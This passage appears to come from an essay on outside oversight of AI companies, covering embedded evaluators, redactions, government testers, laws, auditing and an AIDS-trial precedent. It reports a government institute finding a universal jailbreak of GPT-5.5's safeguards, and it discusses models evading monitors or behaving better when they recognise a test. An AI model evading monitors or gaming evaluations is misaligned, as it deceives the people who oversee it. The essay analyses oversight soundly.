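Both accounts could be true. A researcher whose job includes briefing evaluators might still send them a document she had no permission to share. OpenAI also has good reason to enforce its rules, because safety staff may know how to get past a model's safeguards. The company can't protect that knowledge if employees each decide for themselves whom to tell.

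A company can also enforce a reasonable rule selectively, against people whose information embarrasses it. To find out whether OpenAI did so, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, who had approved it, and whether colleagues had shared similar things without punishment. OpenAI's investigation is weak evidence on this, since the company was a party to the dispute.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious with evaluators. Daniel Ford's questioning of the government's reactor experts in 1972 worked because researchers at government laboratories admitted their doubts. Outside evaluators also need a company's staff to be open about their doubts.

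### Why whistleblower law probably did not help

American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to particular recipients. California's general law covers an employee who reports suspected illegal activity to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

The state's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, goes further for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. But they have to report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem, which excludes private evaluators such as METR.

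Federal trade secrets law has a similar gap. It gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected offence, but not to people who disclose it to an evaluator.

These laws also protect people who report that something is wrong. The researchers say their contact with outside groups was ordinary work, so they may not have made a report that the laws cover. They would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns with their managers.

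Legislators could add evaluators to the list of protected recipients. They would then have to decide which groups count as evaluators, or an employee could give secrets to anyone who claimed to be one.

### From visitors to embedded evaluators

By the time of the dismissals, both companies had promised outsiders much more access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. (JPMorgan's examiners nevertheless missed the risks that led to its 2012 loss.)

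Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, explains the need for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. The danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, and nobody can assess those by testing the model alone. A finished model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

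Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory).

The table compares the three agreements whose published terms are clearest. METR's terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and METR's own report. The other terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

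| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Transluce staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Time | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge; the first assessment took 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts |
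| Money | No payment for the first assessment; free use of models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No payment; OpenAI supplies equipment and computing power |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
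| What the evaluator can say about its limits | Whether the company removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions, and what it could not assess | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected its conclusions |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which could veto publication of METR's conclusions in earlier reviews, has also given up that power.

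### One part of one model's training

OpenAI's agreements offer less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge.

Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, complained soon after its pilot began that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at a group called Nightingale warned that such limited access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

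This limit matters because of the claims Apollo is supposed to test, which include that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight and that models have not attempted subversion while working inside OpenAI. One clear example would refute either claim, but supporting it requires a wide search. Suppose training has ten stages, and one of them taught the model to evade its monitors. An evaluator who could see only one stage, chosen at random, would have a 90% chance of missing the problem. If she reported finding nothing, a reader who didn't know how little she had seen would be far too reassured.

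Six weeks before announcing the pilot, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It accepted OpenAI's terms anyway, but treated the right to explain the pilot's limits as essential. That right has already been useful, since within three weeks of the announcement the public knew that the pilot was narrower than Altman's pledge, and OpenAI had a reason to widen it.

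The narrow scope of METR's agreement with OpenAI is easier to defend. The agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is harder to call oversight because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but it would be helping OpenAI improve its product, not holding the company to account.

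### Can evaluators repeat what employees tell them?

Embedded evaluators can talk to employees every day, but under its terms Apollo may publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This is defensible because an employee may be repeating gossip or may know only part of a project, while a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it says. Employees might also speak more freely if they know a stray remark won't appear in a public report.

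However, the rule is likely to work worst when an employee disagrees with the company. If a researcher told Apollo she thought a test was badly designed, but her managers disagreed, OpenAI would have little reason to confirm her view, and Apollo might not be able to repeat the test. The public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Ford faced no such rule at the cooling hearing, where government researchers could state their own doubts in public.

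Evaluators also need to check a company's official answers. During METR's 2025 review, Anthropic had to correct an answer about how it had trained a model. METR managed only one staff interview before publishing that review, but its 2026 assessment included about fifteen.

### The redacted evidence on AI progress

In its first long assessment inside Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. At 1.3 times the old pace, Anthropic would make about 16 months' worth of progress in a year, and at three times the old pace it would make three years' worth.

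METR's published benchmark results leave much of this uncertainty unresolved. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

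METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the report shows which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem. One trustworthy reader might have been enough if the evidence had been clear, but when informed people could reasonably disagree about it, the public needs to hear from more than one of them, just as Goldman's novice needs two experts to compare. Here the public hears only from METR and Anthropic, and Anthropic broadly agrees with METR.

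On 27 November Liam Byrne, the member of parliament who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

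### Secrets that help attackers and secrets that help competitors

Anthropic shows evaluators evidence that it withholds from the public. It says some of this evidence could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training.

The first reason is strong, and acting on it need not keep much from the reader. A report can leave out how testers got past a safeguard and still include the fact that it took them two hours. The reader has to trust the testers, but still learns the important fact.

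Commercial secrets are harder to remove without weakening the argument. In Anthropic's case, the evidence is often itself a trade secret. To judge whether AI is speeding up research, an outsider needs to know how much computing power and staff a company uses, how its employees work with AI, and how fast its models improve, and a competitor would want the same information.

Anthropic said the redactions in METR's report were meant to avoid accelerating other AI developers. If AI is advancing too fast for people to manage the risks, telling other companies how to go faster would make the problem worse, so there is a safety reason for secrecy. But Anthropic also profits from staying ahead, so it would have a motive for secrecy even if the safety concern were not sincere. The safety reason could also justify withholding almost any useful fact about how the company trains models.

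Outsiders can't judge whether that argument justifies a particular redaction, but someone who has read the missing passages can, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions in March 2026. A second evaluator could also read the same evidence and reach its own conclusion without publishing any secrets.

A company could also show the full report to a few outsiders who have promised confidentiality. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation. A parliamentary committee would be more independent, but it would need expert advisers to understand the evidence, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

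Many secrets also become less sensitive over time. Details of how Anthropic trained a model in early 2026 may be worth little to competitors by 2028, especially if AI keeps advancing this fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that anyone who withholds part of a decision's record should say why and for how long. White gave the committee a reason but didn't say when it might see the evidence.

### Who can stop a decision?

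The evaluators' right to publish is valuable, but Rosenbacke and colleagues don't count the ability to warn as control. By their definition, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or limit it in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. At most AI companies today, they write, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

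They want a supervisor that the company neither pays nor directs and that has the authority to stop a decision. They would also require companies to say who has that authority now. A good answer would include a name, the date the arrangement began, something others can measure, and a power to stop decisions that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has ever done either, they want the company to admit it. They also think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number stopped.

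Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. He also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

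Gyges's point about authority is hard to answer, and it weakens Amodei's comparison with banking, because a supervisor can order a bank to improve its controls while METR can only publish. His argument about social ties is less decisive. METR has criticised Anthropic sharply in public, and a ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who understand these models. Gyges also wrote a month before Anthropic announced the October terms, which removed the veto but gave METR no power to stop anything.

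Transluce probably comes closest to having such a power, though only indirectly. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. In 2024, OpenAI gave this committee the authority to delay a model's release, but its members sit on the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

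### Paying for independent supervision

METR and Transluce avoid one conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies. They still rely on the companies for access and computing power, and donations may not pay for enough staff to watch several large companies all year.

Anthropic has also turned to a much bigger organisation, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, Anthropic's share alone would pay for 400 of them over that period. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason not to alarm them. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

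Industry money can fund independent supervision if companies have no choice about paying. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges fees to the banks it supervises, and a bank that dislikes an examiner's report still has to pay. A compulsory levy on AI companies could work the same way, although it would require a law.

### The case against giving evaluators a veto

There are good arguments against letting an organisation like METR block a release. A veto would move the value judgement about how much risk to accept from one group of unelected experts to another. The evaluator might also become too cautious, since people would blame it for a disaster it had allowed but seldom notice the benefits lost when it blocked a model. And as long as companies grant access voluntarily, they could choose a reviewer that never blocks a release.

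A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. An evaluator who found a serious gap in a safety argument could pause the decision until the company answered in writing. If the answer was inadequate, the evaluator could take the matter to the board, and then to a public authority with the power to impose a longer delay. The evaluator would decide only whether a question deserved an answer, leaving a body with a public mandate to decide how much danger was acceptable. Even short holds would have drawbacks, and companies would want a limit on how many an evaluator could impose.

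Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to start by publishing who can already stop a decision. They leave contracts and laws for later, and they don't expect companies to let outsiders stop a decision immediately. They also want companies to publish how long it takes to build a new system and how long to check one.

The available figures suggest that checking is too slow. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic's models improved in that time by as much as they used to in about five months. EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic would now wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. An outside evaluator who first saw a model at the start of those 14 days would have little chance of finding a subtle problem, but one who had followed its training for months might know where to look.

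## AI regulators, government testers and the duty to give reasons

A regulator's orders are legally binding on a company, unlike METR's advice about a release. Britain, the United States and the European Union have set up public bodies to test advanced AI models or supervise their developers. Officials can use technical expertise to hide a weak decision as easily as executives can, so somebody has to question them too.

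### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 the British government had hardly anyone who could test an advanced model, so it set up a taskforce to recruit them. The taskforce's first progress report, quoted in Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, described "hiring technical AI experts into government at start-up speed". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused its work on national security. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts two changes of mandate in 15 months and notes that bias and discrimination ended up outside the institute's remit. Ministers could make these changes without a parliamentary vote because no Act of Parliament defines the institute's job.

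The institute publishes its test reports, a survey of what the most advanced models can do, and its testing software, Inspect. Other researchers can use Inspect to repeat a test on any model they can access, and so challenge a finding without the institute's permission. They can't do this before a company releases the model, when a challenge would be most useful. A parliamentary committee can also question the institute. Rost applied Bovens's definition of accountability and rated the institute "adequate", the second best of four grades, though the ratings are one person's judgement.

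The government's testing institute can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees, and if the company refuses, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. A member of parliament who saw no report on a new model wouldn't know whether the institute had decided not to test it or the company had refused.

### Six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards

In April 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and judged it the best model in the world at individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI released a version to the public anyway and relied on safeguards to make it refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users.

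The institute's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round those safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

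Blocking the known jailbreaks gives little evidence about those nobody has found yet. Suppose experts working on the repaired safeguards would need *T* hours on average to find a new one, and are equally likely to succeed in any hour. By the rule of three, which also applied to Anthropic's staff survey, the chance that they find nothing in 3*T* hours is about 5%. To show that the safeguards had become ten times as strong, meaning that *T* was now at least 60 hours, testers would have to search for about 180 hours without finding one. Five people could have done that in a week, but OpenAI was not obliged to wait for the result.

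Transformer concluded that the public was relying on a company "grading its own homework", though it accepted that the new safeguards might be perfectly good. The institute's work was still valuable, because without it the public would have had only OpenAI's account of how strong the original safeguards were. But the institute could only report what it found, while OpenAI decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

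### Unpublished standards in Washington

The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models before release with the companies' agreement. Transformer relays reports that the department had lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as the center's director before choosing in April 2026 Chris Fall, the former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. A researcher from the companies would know where their tests are weak but might be too close to the companies, while a science administrator would be more independent but would depend more on the staff.

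A White House executive order set up a voluntary review of new models before release, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that in practice the administration already expects companies to get approval. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators had partisan reasons to find fault, but if officials can influence which models reach the public, it is fair to ask what test result would make those officials object.

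When an American agency issues a formal order, it normally has to give reasons, and a court can cancel the order if the reasons are inadequate, even though judges defer to agencies on scientific questions. When the government instead advises a company privately under a voluntary scheme, a court has much less to review, and a company that needs the government's goodwill may not want to sue.

Officials could explain their decisions more fully without revealing anything dangerous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that use AI, publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory committee meetings and can recall products. Rost gives the FDA the top grade for accountability. A testing body could publish what it tested, what it concluded and what evidence would have changed that conclusion, without publishing the details of any jailbreak.

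The FDA has an easier job, however, because most of the AI devices it approves perform one narrow task that its reviewers can still assess. Rost makes a related point about nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges without being as skilled as the engineers who built them. Testers can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model has none.

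### Who counts as an expert?

Some critics think governments have given computer scientists too much authority over AI. One is Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. He reported in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023) that 22 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

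Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that planned a national computing service for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 members to be technical experts, although the reason for the service was the economic concern that high computing costs might be keeping smaller players out of AI. The task force's 104-page report explained in detail how to run the service but gave only two paragraphs to that concern. Mittelsteadt thinks the problem barely existed. I doubt that, since training a leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars, but the report should have argued that the problem was real.

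In the Edinburgh piece, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger draw their evidence from older technologies. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. During the COVID pandemic, pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, often failed to detect dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a brief by Oduro and Kneese for the research institute Data & Society, cites official reports on two self-driving car crashes. Both cars had suitable safety features, but their human operators rarely used them or hesitated to use them.

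These examples show that safety depends on how people behave and how their bodies differ, and that engineers can miss both. They support hiring other experts, such as psychologists, doctors and social scientists, but they don't show who should decide how much danger is acceptable. Vallor and Luger raise that question separately when they ask which technical expert can judge what makes a harm "significant". Google DeepMind didn't answer it either, leaving "severe harm" undefined in its safety case. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that companies are a poor choice for setting such standards because they lack independence and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them.

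The defenders' best argument is that governments had too little skill to check anything. Mittelsteadt concedes much of this. He cites a survey in which 87% of federal leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources, and half of agencies said earlier AI programmes had failed for lack of expertise. The Knight essay cites scholars who conclude that developers will have to manage the risks themselves, since they have most of the knowledge and money. Relying on industry in this way can let companies influence their own safety standards, as happened when Japan's nuclear regulator took its tsunami standards from a body the power companies influenced.

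The GPT-5.5 case also supports the defenders. A committee of lawyers and philosophers would not have found a jailbreak in six hours, and would have had little to discuss without one. I think governments were right to hire technical experts first, but it would be a mistake to let those experts also decide which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable. In Britain, ministers decided to drop bias from the institute's remit. The critics may dislike that choice, but ministers have to answer to Parliament for it.

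### What the law makes companies explain

A law can require a company to publish its safety test results, to publish the reasoning that led from those results to a release, or to let somebody contest that reasoning. Existing laws mostly require companies to publish the results.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the logic of SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

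Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, but it doesn't have to set out the full argument that this particular model is safe enough.

The company can redact trade secrets and security information, but it has to keep the original for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material. This is a good rule because an investigator can later check whether the company redacted honestly.

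The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or misleads people about catastrophic risk. Nobody can use the law to challenge a framework for accepting too much risk, so a company can comply by following a weak one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have examined the company's judgement itself. The governor's amendments removed that clause.

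The EU requires companies to give much more of their reasoning, but the public sees less of it. Developers of general-purpose AI models can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. A company that has signed the code's safety chapter must send a report to the EU AI Office, which enforces these rules, before it puts one of its most capable models on the European market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain how the company reached its decision, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. DeepMind's safety case on scheming did not include such conditions. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

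The AI Office can also challenge the company's reasoning. It can demand documents, test a model, and require changes or a withdrawal. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can send it a formal alert, with reasons, if the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Outside experts can therefore raise a problem that officials have missed or would prefer to ignore.

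Much of this system is still untested. Rost reports complaints that industry had better access than civil society groups when experts drafted the code, and that those groups can't get the documents they need to audit high-risk AI systems themselves. Citizens may benefit from the AI Office's questions but will find it hard to judge how good those questions were.

Few people know enough to run such systems, and they often move between government and AI companies. According to the Carnegie report's list of contributors, one of its writers later joined Anthropic, one of its advisers joined OpenAI, and another writer joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report. But any regulator that needs such people will hire from the companies it supervises and lose staff to them.

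### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the company | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
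| What the company has to meet | Its own framework, if a verifier finds it adequate | The conditions for a licence | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who can stop a release | The government, if a model is dangerous enough | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |

FRONTIER would go further than California by having someone judge whether a company's framework is good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends FRONTIER's use of private verifiers by arguing that the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government. The public would still see only part of the evidence, because companies could redact their published reports for several reasons, including trade secrets, according to a summary of the July version from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per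 day.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter from a coalition that wants the government, rather than companies, to set binding standards. The signatories include Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which don't test AI models. They didn't need to, because their argument was about who should make the rules. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the coalition asked for and is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

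It would also be slow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they used to, as METR estimates, they would progress as much in those 18 months as they previously did in three years.

The companies are also trying to shape the law. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Lawmakers need the companies' technical advice, but they can get it without letting the companies write the first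 draft of the law.

A government with the power to block a model would owe reasons for its decisions too, but the bills' supporters have said more about fairness to companies than about explanations to everyone else. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process". A company whose model was blocked would have lawyers, evidence and a strong reason to sue, while people who thought the government had approved a dangerous model might have no right to sue, and would have little evidence if they did. Officials would therefore have much more reason to explain a refusal carefully than an approval. Congress could correct this by making the regulator publish its reasons for both, as the FDA does when it authorises a device.

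### Who audits the auditors?

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January to review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. An auditor who began on 31 December and took as long as METR did at Anthropic would finish in mid-March, about six weeks after the target date for the committee meeting.

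*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a much fuller system, in which auditors would examine whole companies, including how they make safety decisions, as well as finished models. Auditors would choose their own tests and have access to staff and confidential records. They would report their confidence on a four-level scale.

At the lowest level of auditing, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors have more access and rely less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so no current audit can rule out that the company has deceived the auditor. Publishing an audit's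 level would help members of parliament, who could otherwise mistake a limited check for a thorough one.

Under the proposal, each audit would also state its assumptions, and its findings would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. For example, if the auditors had assumed that a model had no internet access and the company later connected it, nobody could cite the audit as evidence of safety any longer.

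Companies usually pay their auditors and can choose lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and exploring other ways to pay auditors. They also propose that auditors earn accreditation and that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it. The government would give final approval to this body's standards.

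This supervisor matters more than the accreditation scheme, which Brundage and colleagues would leave to the "AI evaluation ecosystem". Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know what a good audit requires, but they would benefit from rules that favoured their methods or kept newcomers out. A profession that alone decides who may join it can also become slow to punish its members, as the inquiry into Harold Shipman found with the General Medical Council.

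Their model for the supervisor is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Until then, accountants had largely policed one another. By law, exactly two of the board's five members must be or have been certified public accountants. The federal securities regulator appoints all five and must approve the board's rules.

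Most members of a body that oversees AI auditors should have no background in AI companies or the firms that audit them, and the body should have its own technical staff. Those members couldn't judge whether a jailbreak test was well designed, but they could ask why no auditor had ever failed a company, or why auditors who depended on one client gave more favorable verdicts.

Outside members would not be enough to keep the supervisor independent. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because people it had hired from the accounting board helped it learn which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine. An AI supervisor would face the same danger, since every firm in the field would want to hire staff who knew which tests an auditor would have to pass next.

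## Lay people in technical decisions, from AIDS trials to AI

Lay members of a medical council or an audit board can ask useful questions without mastering the profession's work. American AIDS activists went much further in the late 1980s. They argued with medical researchers about how to test drugs, won several of those arguments, and got seats on the committees that planned the tests. Some people now want the public to have a similar say over AI.

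### Patients who learned how trials work

In 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. It helped many patients for a while, but the virus mutated to resist it, and some people could not tolerate it. The same year, activists in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which became known for its protests. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) describes how some of its members also taught themselves enough science to criticise the design of drug trials.

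One dispute was about who could take part in the trials. Many researchers wanted "clean" trials of similar patients, because a difference in outcomes is easier to attribute to the drug when the patients are otherwise alike. Activists replied that doctors would have to apply the results to all sorts of people. Black and Latino people made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of participants in the government's trials. Researchers often excluded women who might become pregnant. Standard limits on liver test results also ruled out many people with haemophilia, who had caught HIV from contaminated blood products.

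The activists largely won this argument. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles calling for broader entry rules, one by a group of biostatisticians and the other by Thomas Merigan, a leading AIDS researcher. The statisticians also wanted patients' organisations to help plan trials. The medical ethicist Robert Levine admitted that a problem with the usual exclusions hadn't occurred to him until the activist Mark Harrington explained it.

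Researchers seem to have accepted these arguments largely on their merits, since many of the proposed practices were already standard in cancer trials. David Byar, one of the statisticians, said his colleagues knew most of this already but weren't applying it. The activists therefore had allies among the experts, as Daniel Ford did at the hearing on reactor cooling. Their case was weaker on race and sex. Ellen Cooper, who oversaw antiviral drugs at the FDA, noted that patients differ in many ways, and that nobody had shown these were the differences most likely to change how a drug worked.

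Good arguments might not have been enough without protests. In May 1990 about a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, and police arrested 82 of them. The activists wanted seats in the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the network of researchers that ran the government's trials. Many of the researchers objected, and one asked how they could seriously discuss a promising drug with somebody convinced that an unproven one was a marvel. But Anthony Fauci, whose institute paid for the trials, opened the meetings and gave 22 community representatives regular seats on the committees.

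### What should count as a result?

Activists also wanted faster answers. Researchers usually judged an AIDS drug by counting deaths and serious infections, which took years and required many patients. Suppose 10% of patients die within a year on an old drug and 7% on a new one. In a trial with 100 patients on each drug, the expected deaths are 10 and 7, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 4, so a gap of 3 could easily be due to chance. With 1,500 patients on each drug, the expected deaths are 150 and 105. The gap is then 45 with a standard deviation of about 15, which is hard to attribute to chance.

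A surrogate marker is a laboratory measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, and a trial that uses one can produce results in weeks. HIV destroys CD4 cells, which the immune system needs, so many activists argued that a drug that raised CD4 counts must be doing some good. Fauci also favoured using CD4 counts as a marker. Project Inform, a patients' group in San Francisco, compared demanding definitive proof to studying combustion while the house burned down.

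Susan Ellenberg, a statistician at Fauci's institute, pointed out a gap in this reasoning. A falling CD4 count predicted that a patient would get worse, but it didn't follow that raising the count with a drug would help the patient live longer. There was a precedent in heart medicine, where certain drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, a warning sign, but tripled the risk of sudden death from cardiac arrest.

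The FDA nevertheless approved ddI in 1991 and ddC, for use with AZT, in 1992, relying heavily on the drugs' effects on CD4 counts. ddC was the first drug released under a new policy of "accelerated approval", based on a proposal by activists. A company could sell a drug for a deadly disease because of its effect on a surrogate marker, but had to show afterwards that patients benefited.

According to Epstein, members of the committee that advised the FDA on ddI tried to separate science from policy. They said they were allowing patients to take a risk they wanted to take, not endorsing ddI or CD4 counts as scientifically proven. The distinction was reasonable because the patients would bear most of the consequences of waiting or of taking a bad drug.

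But approving ddI in 1991 could also limit what people learned about the drug later. Deborah Cotton, who voted against approval, worried that patients would abandon the trials once their own doctors could prescribe it. Patients who accepted more uncertainty for themselves might therefore have left later patients with more uncertainty too. The main trial finished anyway, and in 1992 it confirmed that ddI had a modest benefit.

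### "We were naive"

Things went worse with ddC. The case for combining it with AZT relied on small studies. The best known divided 56 patients among six dosing schedules and had no control group. In 1993 a larger trial found that the combination was no better than AZT alone for patients who had already taken AZT. Harrington (1996) writes in *Access Versus Answers* that the manufacturer, Roche, never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised. By then he thought the FDA would find it nearly impossible to withdraw an approved drug unless the side effects were horrifying.

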